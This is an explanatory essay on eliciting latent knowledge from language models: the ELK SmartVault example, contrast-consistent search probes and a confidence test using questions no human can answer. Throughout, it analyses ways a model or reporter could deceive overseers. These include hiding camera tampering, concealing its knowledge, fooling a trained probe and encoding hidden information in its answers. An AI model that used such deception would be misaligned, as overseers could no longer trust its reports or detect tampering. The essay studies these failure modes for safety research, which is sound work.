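# Separating a model's knowledge from human imitation using questions beyond human competence

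## Why a model's answers may show what people believe and not what it knows

One problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, is separating what a model knows from what it has learned that people say. The problem arises because a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns first by predicting enormous amounts of human writing and then by producing answers that human judges like. When someone asks it a question, it may give the answer its internal information supports or the answer a person would give, and the two can differ where people are mistaken or ignorant.

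Researchers use the term latent knowledge for information that a model has and uses internally but does not necessarily report. Eliciting it matters most when nobody can check the answer another way. In 2022 Collin Burns, then at UC Berkeley, suggested using questions that no human can settle. On these questions, a representation of human opinion should indicate no clear answer, while a representation of the model's own view should indicate one with high confidence. Whether this can work depends on how a model comes to imitate people and whether it represents anything besides what people would say.

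### Two sources of imitation

During pre-training, the first stage of training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the network to give more probability to the token that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the text is true. If most pages on a subject repeat a mistake, the network predicts those pages better by giving the mistake a high probability.

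Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, give common misconceptions as an example of what a model can pick up by imitating human text. They also tried to produce a similar effect by putting several wrongly answered questions before the one being tested. Accuracy held up in most of the models they tested, but UnifiedQA's fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, roughly what one would expect from a system that continues a text whose author keeps getting things wrong.

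The other source is human approval. After pre-training, developers usually have people rate or compare the model's answers, then train it further to give more answers like the highly rated ones. If raters cannot detect an error, they rate a wrong answer that reads well as highly as a right one, and sometimes higher. Burns and colleagues argue that larger models alone probably won't fix either problem, because both come from what the training rewards and have little to do with the model's ability.

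Training a model to predict text pulls it towards what people write, which includes fiction, jokes and lies, while training it for approval pulls it towards what one group of raters finds convincing. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), pre-training teaches the network behind a current assistant to simulate a huge range of characters, and later training refines one of them, called the Assistant. The paper compares the network to the author of a story. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may have the fact wrong too. A reader can't tell which from the line alone, and someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot is in much the same position.

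### How a model can know more than its authors

A model trained on human text can know things that no human wrote down, as chess shows. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network only on game transcripts and found that it could sometimes play better than every player in its data. The model reached a rating of 1500 after learning to imitate players rated 1000, according to Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. Under the standard rating formula, a player with a 500-point advantage should take about 95% of the points.

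Averaging is part of the explanation. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move in a given position tends to be better than the typical player's move. A network that has learned how often people play each move can be set to always choose the most likely one, and it then behaves like a majority vote.

Abreu and colleagues tested this and two other routes in an invented world of fictional people and places, so the model could not have seen the facts before. They generated paragraphs from simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the paragraphs. In one version, each expert was right about only a fifth of the facts and wrong about the rest, and the errors differed from expert to expert. With 100 such experts, the model got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer. When the researchers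 instead sampled answers in proportion to the model's probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. So the same model can perform like a poor expert or a very good one, depending on how its answers are selected.

Averaging fails when most people share a misconception. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. In a second experiment, each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but tended to write about topics it knew. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy.

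The third route matters most here because it yields answers that no contributor had. The researchers asked questions that needed two facts, each known to a different expert. A somewhat larger model answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a method based on simple shortcuts. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. The gain is real but modest, and the setting was artificial. Abreu and colleagues also note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills.

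Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues more generally, in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply two large primes and post the product followed by the factors, but a reader has to factor the product to predict what comes next. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment found, and a news story records what happened that day, so predicting either one well requires some understanding of the world as well as of the writer. Similarly, an actor who can predict exactly which errors you will make need not be as error-prone as you are.

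This shows that the training task has no ceiling at human level, but not what a real network, with limited size and data, will learn from it. In a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that a model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or do that thinking by predicting human reasoning. One could compare a model's direct forecast of how a news story ends with the forecast it reaches by predicting a person reasoning step by step about the ending. If the second is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano thought each method was better in some respects. Another reply to the essay points out that the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic error is often to run the same faulty process that produced it, in which case the model need not hold the right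 answer anywhere.

### The objection that there are only simulated humans

Some people who work on these questions go further and argue that a model trained purely on text contains only simulated humans and has no hidden opinion of its own, because it learned to reproduce the processes by which people produce text. The nearest thing to such an opinion would be a kind of pooled estimate, drawn from everything people have written, which the network adjusts to suit whichever speaker it is imitating. On this argument, later training might create a more definite point of view, but pre-training alone cannot.

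The usual answer is that predicting people well requires keeping track of more than their opinions. Marks and colleagues give a short story, completed by a model that had only been pre-trained, in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. She doesn't know that he wants the job himself, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story sensibly, a network has to distinguish what is true from what Linda believes. If it does so for stories in general, something like a notion of truth that belongs to no particular speaker would be useful for this.

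That answer seems right, though incomplete. Even the pooled estimate that the objectors allow would exceed what any one author knows. But their objection matters for Burns's suggestion, because if a model contained only pooled human opinion, that opinion would be undecided on a question that nobody can settle, and researchers would find no confident answer in the model. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their picture of simulated characters is.

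### The vault and the diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the best-known statement of the problem, usually called ELK. The report uses cameras instead of text, which makes the difficulty easier to see.

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. Its owners can watch the room through a camera but cannot work the machinery, so they leave that to an AI. The AI is built around a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences, uses a model of the owners' judgements to rate the predicted footage, and carries out the sequence whose footage is rated best.

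Footage of a diamond on a pedestal looks equally good whether the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the camera, so a plan that ends with a false picture and a stolen diamond can rank highest. Yet the model could hardly predict the false picture unless its computation somewhere reflected the tampering. In that sense, it "knows" about the tampering. Christiano and colleagues look for cases where the model understands the question, gives an answer that is plainly wrong about something concrete, and correctly predicts the visible effects of the event its answer denies.

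The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The owners can train it on situations simple enough for them to label with certainty, and hope that it also answers honestly in situations they cannot follow. This training could produce two quite different reporters.

The **direct translator** reads the predictor's internal computation and puts it into human terms. For example, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator would find the diamond among those points and convert its coordinates into "in the vault", "in the robber's bag" or "out of the country". The **human simulator** uses only the footage and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would conclude.

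| What happens | Can people label it correctly? | Direct translator: is the diamond in the room? | Human simulator: is the diamond in the room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put and the camera works | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering clumsily with the camera | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it after tampering that nobody could notice | No | **No** | **Yes** |

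Training compares the reporter's answers with the labels people supply, so it only covers situations like those in the first three rows. Both reporters score perfectly there, so the data does not favour the honest one. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not. Extra cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, since a capable enough system might find plans that get past every sensor. They also consider a series of cleverer training schemes and describe how almost every one could still produce a bad reporter.

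A language model presents the same difficulty, but less clearly, because it has no separate reporter and its predictions and answers are both text. Christiano and colleagues thought models might become less comprehensible as they reach and pass human abilities. If that happens, they wrote, it will be increasingly unclear whether a model is using words to express its own conclusions or to predict what a human would say.

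### Probability, confidence and calibration

Burns's suggestion depends on how sure an answer is. For a yes-or-no question, a *probability* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the available information favours "Yes", with 0.5 favouring neither side. *Confidence* is the distance from 0.5 in either direction, regardless of whether the answer is right. For example, 0.97 is a confident Yes and 0.03 is an equally confident No.

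*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the answers turn out right. Suppose three forecasters each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is Yes for half of them. The first gives a probability of 0.5 every time, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The second gives each answer with 90% confidence and is right 90 times, which is both calibrated and informative. The third also claims 90% confidence but is right only 60 times, which is overconfident.

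Calibration belongs to a batch of answers, as a single answer is simply right or wrong. It also takes outcomes to measure. For questions whose answers nobody ever learns, there is no way to check directly whether a model's confidence is deserved. (Readers of the original paper should know that Burns and colleagues use "calibrated" for something else, namely shifting a model's threshold until half of its predictions fall on each answer.)

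### Four kinds of question people cannot answer

For Burns's suggestion, a hard question is one that no human can currently settle but a more capable model might. People fail to answer questions for several reasons, and only some of these reasons make a question hard in this sense.

Some questions are too hard for the person supervising the model but not for experts, such as an organic chemistry question put to a layperson. Researchers like these questions because a chemist can mark the answers afterwards. But the model has probably read a good deal of chemistry. A representation of what the layperson would say should give a probability near 0.5, while a representation of what a chemist would say would be as confident as a representation of the truth. In an experiment, these questions can stand in for ones that no human can answer, with the layperson representing humanity, but they cannot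 show that a confident answer is more than expert opinion.

Questions about the future, such as whether a given bill will be law by next summer, count as beyond human competence if the model has some basis for a better forecast than people can make. Their great advantage is that somebody can eventually score the answers. But people often already have expectations about the future. If everyone gives the bill an 80% chance, a model that faithfully imitates people will also give 80%. Some events also depend so much on chance that even a very well-informed model should remain unsure.

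**An answer exists, but nobody can find it.** In an online discussion of its report, ARC argued that it is easy to construct examples in which the diamond has unambiguously stayed in the vault or left it, yet nothing a human could do would reveal which. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, mentioned microscopic robots that filter everything a person sees. Questions like these come closest to what the suggestion needs, provided the model has enough information to work out the answer. Whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on the morning he died also has an answer, but no evidence about it survives, so a model that was confident either way would be overconfident. By contrast, a huge number determines its own factors, so a system with enough ability could work them out. In many of these cases there is no way to mark the model's answers, though anyone can check factors by multiplying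 them together.

**Some questions have no fact of the matter.** People often include claims about which political values are better in this group, along with borderline cases, where the facts are known and people are only unsure whether a word such as "tampering" applies. Christiano and colleagues set the borderline cases aside, and Burns and colleagues ask for questions with a well-defined answer. Questions with no fact of the matter cannot serve as hard questions, because there is nothing for a better-informed model to know, but they can serve as a control. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, used political value claims this way by mixing them with mathematics problems, reasoning that a sound method should give the political claims scores in the middle of the range.

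## The proposal: look for confident answers where people have none

If a model represents both what people would say and its own view, researchers have to find the two representations inside the network before they can compare them on hard questions. Checking answers won't separate them, because the two mostly agree on any question people can grade. Burns proposes first using a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for patterns in the network that behave as truth would, without using any correct answers. Researchers would then use hard questions to decide which of those patterns is the model's own view.

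Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in their 2022 paper. The second part comes from a companion post that December, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge..." Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (Burns, 2022).

### How CCS finds a candidate

As a language model processes a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Later layers compute the output from these activations. If the network represents whether a statement is true, its activations should contain some trace of this. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts an answer from the activations without changing the network.

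Researchers usually train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. CCS instead uses the logical fact that the answer to a clear-cut question can't be both Yes and No.

The method starts by turning each question into a *contrast pair*. "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, one ending in the answer "Yes" and the other in "No". One text must be true and the other false, but nobody has to say which. The researchers run both through the network and record the activations at the last token, normally in the last layer. This gives two lists of numbers, φ⁺ for the "Yes" text and φ⁻ for the "No" text.

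The two texts differ in their truth and in their last word, and the last word probably has the larger effect on the activations, as researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, point out in a 2026 account of the method. CCS deals with the last word's effect by *normalisation*. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, then does the same for the "No" activations. In an invented example with two questions and only one activation per text, the "Yes" average is 11 and the "No" average is 2.

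| Question | "Yes" text | "No" text | "Yes" text after normalisation | "No" text after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | −1 | +1 |
| Second | 12 | 1 | +1 | −1 |

In the raw numbers, both "Yes" texts are far above both "No" texts. A probe could be consistent by calling every "Yes" text true and every "No" text false, but it would be useless. Normalisation removes that pattern. The "Yes" text is then above the "No" text for one question and below it for the other, as it would be if one question had the answer Yes and the other No.

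The probe turns a normalised list of activations, z, into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ·z + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The sigmoid function σ maps this total to a number between 0 and 1, so that a total of 0 becomes 0.5 and a large positive total comes close to 1. One can picture θ as a direction in the space of possible activations, with p depending on how far along that direction the statement's activations lie.

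This gives two numbers for each question: p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the probability that the "No" text is true. Training looks for values of θ and b that make the sum of two penalties, or *losses*, as small as possible on average:

consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe that gives 0.5 to everything would minimize it. The confidence loss penalizes that probe because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. CCS needs both losses because a probe that gives 0 to everything would minimize the confidence loss alone.

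| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times from random starting weights and kept the run with the lowest loss, which again requires no labels. To answer a question, they averaged p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, since both should estimate the probability of Yes. In the third row of the table, that average is 0.85.

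On ordinary questions, probes found this way were somewhat more accurate on average than the models' direct answers. But the method finds a *truth-like feature*, meaning a pattern in the activations that is consistent in the way truth would be, whether or not it tracks truth or the model's beliefs. A representation of what people would say could also be such a feature, because people who answer Yes to a question don't normally also answer No. Burns wrote in the post that the paper had not shown how to tell that representation apart from the model's beliefs, and guessed that the models of 2022 had only a rough version of "what a human would say is true".

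### Why a more capable model might contain the right feature

The post is about a hypothetical later model, "GPT-n", that has learned to predict text so well that it knows much more than people do. Burns had three worries about using CCS on such a model. The first was that the method was unreliable, though Burns expected further work to fix this.

The second worry is that the model could know something without evaluating whether a sentence about it is true. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, is far better than any human at Go, but nothing connects what it has learned about the game to English sentences. A probe can't detect the truth of a sentence if the network never computes it. Burns and colleagues list this among the limits of CCS, which requires that the model be able to judge whether a statement is true and that it be doing so at the time.

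Burns answers this worry with a thought experiment in which a prompt lists many questions beyond human ability, each followed by the correct answer, and ends with a new question of the same sort. If the model knows the answer, it should give it, because a text that has been right so far will probably go on being right. To make that prediction, the model would need some internal record of whether answers are true. This record would help it predict text, just as a record of whether a film review is positive or negative helps it predict the rest of the review.

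Nobody could write that prompt, since nobody has the answers. Burns therefore allows for some help, such as a prompt that leads the model to suspect that a truthful superhuman author wrote the text, or a small change in training. In the comments on the post, Burns estimated a chance of about 75–80% that a superhuman model would represent truth in this way, with or without such help. Most of that probability came from the cases with help.

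A reader asked why a model would track truth when tracking the worldview of the most reliable authors would predict their text about as well. Burns agreed that this was likely in many settings, but thought that tracking the truth would improve predictions in at least some, including the imagined prompt. That claim seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

Human writing contains few correct answers to questions that were beyond its authors, so training on it rarely rewards a network for knowing more than they did. The main exceptions are records of how something turned out.

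### From several candidates to one

The third worry is the one that hard questions are meant to solve. Even if GPT-n represents its own view, it will presumably go on representing what people would say, and CCS might find that instead. Burns's answer rests on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
2. Researchers can find all of them.
3. One of them is whether the statement is actually true.
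4. A few further bits of information, which don't require labels, are enough to pick that one out.

The case for the first is that working out what a typical person would think of a statement often helps a network predict text, but working out what Bill Gates in particular would think rarely helps unless the text is about him.

For the second, Burns suggests running a search like CCS repeatedly. After finding one feature, researchers would look for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first. Human opinion and truth agree on almost all easy questions, so if the search used only those, finding a feature for one would rule out the feature for the other. The questions would therefore have to include many that people get wrong or are undecided about.

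The fourth hypothesis is about how many candidates are left to choose from. One *bit* settles a choice between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Burns usually imagined one to three bits remaining, or two to eight candidates, and thought that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not be very different.

A commenter thought this was far too optimistic and gave a small example to show why. Suppose a network stores three facts, each in its own activation, which is +1 for a statement of the fact and −1 for its denial. A probe can give each activation a weight of +1 or −1, so there are eight possible probes. All eight give opposite scores to a statement and its denial, as a truth probe would, but only one gets all three facts right. With d facts there are 2ᵈ such probes. The commenter didn't expect real networks to be this tidy, but did expect them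 to store facts in groups, such as the claims that one political party accepts and another rejects. Combining the groups in different ways would still produce an enormous number of candidates.

Another commenter replied that a network can't have that many features, because its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) limits how many it can learn. The commenter estimated that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the square of the number of activations. But the limit applies to features the network has learned, while the construction counts every direction that CCS would accept, including ones the network never uses, so the two commenters were partly talking about different things. Burns's first hypothesis is plausible for learned features, but a direction with low CCS loss may not be one of them. Hard questions don't help identify the learned features either,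 because all eight probes in the construction are equally confident about everything.

### The confidence test

In the simplest case, researchers have found two candidates, the model's own view and its picture of what a human would say, and need one more bit of information to tell which is which. Burns suggests getting it from questions too hard for people, and credits the idea to Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher. We can call the rule of choosing the candidate that is confident on such questions the *confidence test*.

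To apply it, one needs a measure of confidence. A simple choice is |2p − 1|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is either 0 or 1. Averaging it over the hard questions gives each candidate a score. Here is an invented example with four hard questions:

| Hard question | Feature A: probability of Yes | Feature B: probability of Yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
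| 4 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| **Average confidence** | **0.045** | **0.88** |

Feature A stays close to 0.5 on every question, as one would expect of human opinion, so the test selects feature B. The test should measure the confidence of each answer before averaging, because the plain averages of the probabilities are 0.49 for A and 0.50 for B, which would make B look like the undecided one.

The score doesn't depend on whether B's answers are correct. It relies on the assumption that one of the two candidates is the model's own view, and on the expectation that the other will give uncertain answers. If B were some third thing that gave confident answers, the table would look the same. Burns considers one such case, in which the model also represents what a misaligned AI would say, and proposes a different check for it.

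### Which end means "true"

The confidence test can select a feature without showing which end of it means "true". Replacing each of feature B's probabilities p with 1 − p gives 0.03, 0.96, 0.09 and 0.92, and its score is still 0.88. The same replacement leaves both CCS losses unchanged when a probe is perfectly consistent, so training may produce a probe that gives high probabilities to false statements.

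In their experiments, Burns and colleagues tried both readings on the test questions and reported whichever was more accurate. This requires correct answers, and it means that no probe can score below 50%. In an appendix, they describe a way to choose the reading without correct answers, by joining two statements with "and". Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" at one end and "22 + 59 = 237" at the other. One of these must be true and the other false, so the combined statement "Cats are mammals and 22 + 59 = 237" must be false, and the end where the probe puts it is the false end. This works only if the model can handle combined statements, and the paper doesn't test the method.

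An easier way for the confidence test is to use ordinary questions that people can answer, since both candidates should agree with people on those. A handful of questions like the one about cats would show which end of each feature means "true", and the same reading would then apply to the hard questions. This uses labels, but only ones that people can supply reliably.

### Why the probe should not learn from the hard questions

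The confidence loss in CCS trains a probe to give answers far from 0.5, and the confidence test measures how far from 0.5 its answers are. If researchers trained the probe on the hard questions, the test would partly measure the effect of that training.

Feature A shows how easily this happens. Multiplying its weights θ and its constant b by 30 doesn't change its direction in the activations, but it multiplies the sigmoid's inputs by 30. The four probabilities change from 0.48, 0.53, 0.50 and 0.46 to about 0.08, 0.97, 0.50 and 0.01. The average confidence rises from 0.045 to 0.69, although the feature contains no more information than before. Training would favour this change, because it cuts the average CCS loss on these questions from about 0.23 to 0.06.

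So researchers should fit each probe on ordinary questions, freeze its weights, and only then measure it on hard ones. They should also check its calibration on the ordinary questions, since a probe that gives 0.97 there but is right only 70% of the time will probably give inflated probabilities elsewhere. Burns and colleagues did not calibrate their probes this way and left it as a possible improvement. The version Anthropic describes does not use probabilities. It scores each claim by the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations along the probe's direction. These scores can rank claims, but they have no fixed scale for comparing two features.

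Even a carefully fitted probe may be unreliable on questions unlike those it was trained on. Suppose it assigns p⁺ = 0.97 to the "Yes" text of a hard question and p⁻ = 0.95 to the "No" text. Averaging 0.97 and 1 − 0.95 gives 0.51, which looks undecided, but the probe has assigned a high probability to two contradictory statements. It would therefore be better to report p⁺ and p⁻ separately, and to count a candidate as undecided only if both are near 0.5.

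### When people are confidently wrong

One objection in the discussion below the post is that people are often sure of things that are false, particularly when somebody is deceiving them and they think they have all the relevant information. On such questions, an accurate representation of what people would say would also be confident, and the test couldn't distinguish it from the model's own view.

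Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which they know people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted this and thought the strategy might "just work", though a model that deliberately hid what it knew remained a concern.

The reply is good, but it changes what the test has to achieve. In the SmartVault example, the owners see perfect footage of a diamond and are certain it is there. "Is the diamond in the room?" therefore can't help them choose between the candidates, even though it is the question they need answered. They would have to identify the model's own view using other questions on which people are undecided, then trust the same feature on the question about the diamond. This works only if the model uses the same representation of truth for both kinds of question and the probe reads it equally well in both.

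### Coherence as an alternative

Another commenter suggested separating the candidates by how logically consistent their answers are. If a feature marks "P" and "if P, then Q" as true, it should also mark "Q" as true. Researchers could build many such groups of statements, including combinations with "and" and "or", and count how often each candidate breaks a rule of logic. Similar rules apply to probabilities. For example, if "P" and "if P, then Q" each have a probability of 0.9, then "Q" must have a probability of at least 0.8.

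The reasoning is that more intelligent systems tend to be more consistent, so a superhuman model's own beliefs should break fewer rules than its picture of human beliefs. The commenter thought this might also help with other candidates, such as what would be true in a fictional world. People find it much easier to stay consistent when telling the truth than when telling an equally detailed lie, and there is little reason for a model to make a fiction equally consistent.

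Coherence can be checked on any subject and doesn't require questions that nobody can answer, but it measures something different from confidence. Someone can assign a probability of 0.5 to both P and Q without breaking any rule, so a model's representation of a careful but ignorant human could be perfectly coherent. A model may also represent people as more consistent than they are. It might be most useful to test a candidate for both coherence and confidence on hard questions, since neither test can replace the other. The commenter noted that the extra rules could also be added directly to the CCS loss.

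### Whether truth is the simplest thing to read out

A commenter who had worked on ELK mostly agreed with the post but thought the difficulty depends mainly on how simply the network represents truth. The commenter argued that if a single direction in the activations represents truth, answering honestly is a much simpler rule than almost any of the ways of cheating that Christiano and colleagues describe. Training a probe on ordinary labels would then probably work too, and other truth-like features would not be much of a problem.

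This may not hold for things that people don't understand. A network learns to represent familiar facts in a form close to human sentences because its training text is full of such sentences. It is less clear why it would have a simple representation of whether a sentence is true when nothing in that text covers the fact. "Report the truth" has to be a simpler rule for the reporter to learn than "use what you know to give whatever answer gets the lowest loss", and the commenter didn't think Burns had made a strong case that it would be. Still, the commenter thought truth would probably stay simple to read out, at least for some time past human level.

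So the two differed more in emphasis than in their forecasts. Burns thought researchers could identify truth by combining enough properties, such as negation, confidence on hard questions and coherence. Burns did not think truth had to lie along a single direction, and in preliminary experiments a small neural network probe performed about as well as a linear one, though less reliably. The commenter saw the unlabelled properties mainly as a way to check a probe, and expected training to work better with whatever labels were available.

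Another objection was that any method that relies on how networks happen to represent truth may stop working if developers train a model to satisfy the probe. Training could change the activations so that the probe gave favorable results regardless of the model's knowledge. Burns agreed that the proposal could not, as it stood, withstand such training, but defended it as a way to get honest answers from a model that nobody is training against the probe.

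The commenter who had counted the candidates suggested a use that avoids choosing between them. When the model proposes a plan, researchers could search for any prominent, consistent feature that separates it from obviously good plans, and reject the plan if they find one. If the model correctly represents the plan as bad, that representation will be such a feature, so the search should find it even if nobody can tell which feature is the model's own view. However, researchers would also wrongly reject a plan that only looks bad to people and that the model correctly represents as fine.

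## Arguments about what else could pass or fail the test

The confidence test suits a choice between two candidates, human opinion and the model's own view. But a network could contain something else that gives confident answers to hard questions, and it could know an answer without a probe finding a confident answer in it.

Many of the known cases come from ARC, the group behind the SmartVault report, whose researchers test proposals in a game. A builder proposes a way to train an honest reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a situation in which the method would fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal as soon as the breaker finds one consistent case, even an unlikely one, because they want methods that keep working however capable the model becomes. Their counterexamples therefore show how a proposal could fail, but give little idea of how often it would.

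### Copying experts who don't know

Suppose mathematicians have failed for decades to settle a conjecture. Textbooks describe it as open, so representing its truth as unknown helps a network predict them. If CCS finds this representation of expert opinion and researchers mistake it for the model's own view, they will get probabilities near 0.5 even if the model could work out the answer.

The test then has no clear winner, and the result looks the same as if the model didn't know the answer. Researchers would do better to set a minimum score than to pick whichever candidate is slightly ahead. This failure is safer than most, because a probability of 0.5 doesn't mislead anyone about the answer. Still, because the two cases look the same, finding no confident feature is only weak evidence that a model knows no more than people do.

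One remedy is to avoid famous problems and ask, for example, for the last digit of the second-largest prime factor of a newly chosen 400-digit number. Nobody has written that this digit is unknown, so a network has no such remark to imitate, although it may still generalise from what experts say about similar numbers.

Researchers can also look for the knowledge in the model's predictions. For example, a model might correctly forecast a machine's readings for next week only because it has accounted for a cracked part. If the probe gives "Is the part cracked?" a probability of 0.5, the probe has missed that knowledge.

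### Confident answers picked at random

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals for training an honest reporter that the organisation received in early 2022. Several would reward reporters whose answers vary more, or depend more on the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same.

A bad reporter could get this reward too. Like a human simulator, it first works out which situations a person would think possible after watching the footage, and how likely each one is. It then picks one of them at random and describes it as fact. To make the pick, it uses the predictor's internal state, a long list of numbers that differs from case to case, as a *random seed*, the starting number from which a computer generates random-looking numbers. If people can settle the question, there is only one situation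 to pick, so the answer is right. If they can't, the reporter still gives a definite answer, but it is only a random guess.

Suppose such a feature, C, gives the four invented hard questions probabilities of 0.95, 0.96, 0.06 and 0.03. Its average confidence is 0.91, just above feature B's 0.88, so the test selects C even if B is the model's own view. B and C give opposite answers to the second and third questions. A coherence check wouldn't rule out C, because C describes a complete situation that could have happened, so its answers don't contradict each other.

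Outcomes would expose it. Suppose people give a question a probability p of having the answer Yes, and their probabilities are well calibrated. A reporter that picks at random in proportion to these probabilities is right with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

This is 50% when p is 0.5 and 68% when p is 0.8. Feature C's answers have roughly 95% confidence, so a few dozen questions that somebody later settles would be enough to reveal the problem.

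Without outcomes, researchers could use questions with no fact of the matter, like the political claims in the work of Canavan and colleagues. A feature that indicates confidence on those questions probably does so on every question. Researchers could also change irrelevant details of a question and see whether the answer flips, though this would miss a seed that comes from a stable part of the internal state.

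Other entrants wanted to reward useful answers instead of varied ones. They would give the reporter's answers to a second AI and reward the reporter if that AI then did better at some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations. Random answers should help little with this, but the Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter can use its answers as a code. If ten independent questions each have a 90% chance of the answer Yes, the true answers together carry about 4.7 bits of information, while ten freely chosen answers can carry 10. So on questions that people can't check, coded answers may be more useful to the second AI than true ones.

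Requiring the answers to fit together makes such a code harder to build. The code might still work, because some details, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon, have no connection to anything else people ask about. Whether someone has tampered with the camera can also be such a detail.

A network is unlikely to develop a random-seed scheme unless training rewards varied answers, and Burns's proposal involves no training on the hard questions. However, an ordinary probe could resemble feature C without such a scheme. Researchers fit the probe's direction on familiar questions, and the activations for unfamiliar ones may lie far along that direction for reasons unrelated to truth. This seems a more likely source of false confidence than a random-seed scheme, and experiments have since measured overconfidence in real methods.

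### Superhuman reasoning from human evidence

A human simulator can reason better than people do. Christiano and colleagues encounter this problem when they try to improve the reporter's training data. They describe both the AI and the human as using a *Bayes net*, a set of variables such as "the camera works" and "the diamond is in the room", with rules for how each one affects the probabilities of the others.

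Suppose someone operates the SmartVault by hand, tries to fool a second person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. A person could think of a hundred software flaws, and the operator exploits number 9. The watcher thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that copies the watcher gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

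A reporter that uses human concepts and checks for all hundred flaws also passes the test. It would fail only later, when the AI found an attack based on physics that no person understands, such as a way to corrupt the computer's memory through the behaviour of its transistors.

AI assistants could teach people more of what the AI knows, and those people could then supply the labels. But training a network to predict something may take much less compute than training one to explain it. For example, a system that explains why a protein folds as it does could easily take more compute to train than one that only predicts its shape. With a fixed amount of compute, the AI could therefore still know things that people and their assistants don't.

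Some prize entries proposed training the reporter on the judgements of increasingly careful overseers, H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate H(M), an overseer more careful than any in the data who still misses some kinds of tampering.

A reporter like this can do as well on the confidence test as the model's own view. Ordinary human opinion is undecided on the question about the prime factor, but someone who reasoned perfectly from what people already know could work out the answer. The better human simulator and the model's own view therefore give the same confident answer. Problems that are hard only because they need a lot of reasoning can't separate the two. Researchers would also need questions for which people lack the evidence, such as questions about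 instrument readings that only the model receives.

Even then, a human simulator might adapt. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers installing extra sensors and showing their readings only to the people who label the data. The simulator could work out where the sensors probably are, predict all of their readings, and give the answer a person would reach from the full set.

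New experiments might not settle the matter either. In an extreme case, if tiny machines had replaced the objects in the room, they could imitate the sound of an egg cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

One could ask another AI for an experiment that reveals any tampering, but the experiment might itself tamper with the sensors and produce false evidence. Trusting only short experiments could make the worst tampering look the safest. Suppose that 10N + 100 steps of tampering take N steps to undo. An experiment then needs only 10 steps to reveal 200 steps of tampering, but 300 steps to reveal 3,100. If new tampering takes 200 steps, a limit short enough to exclude it would also exclude the 300-step experiment.

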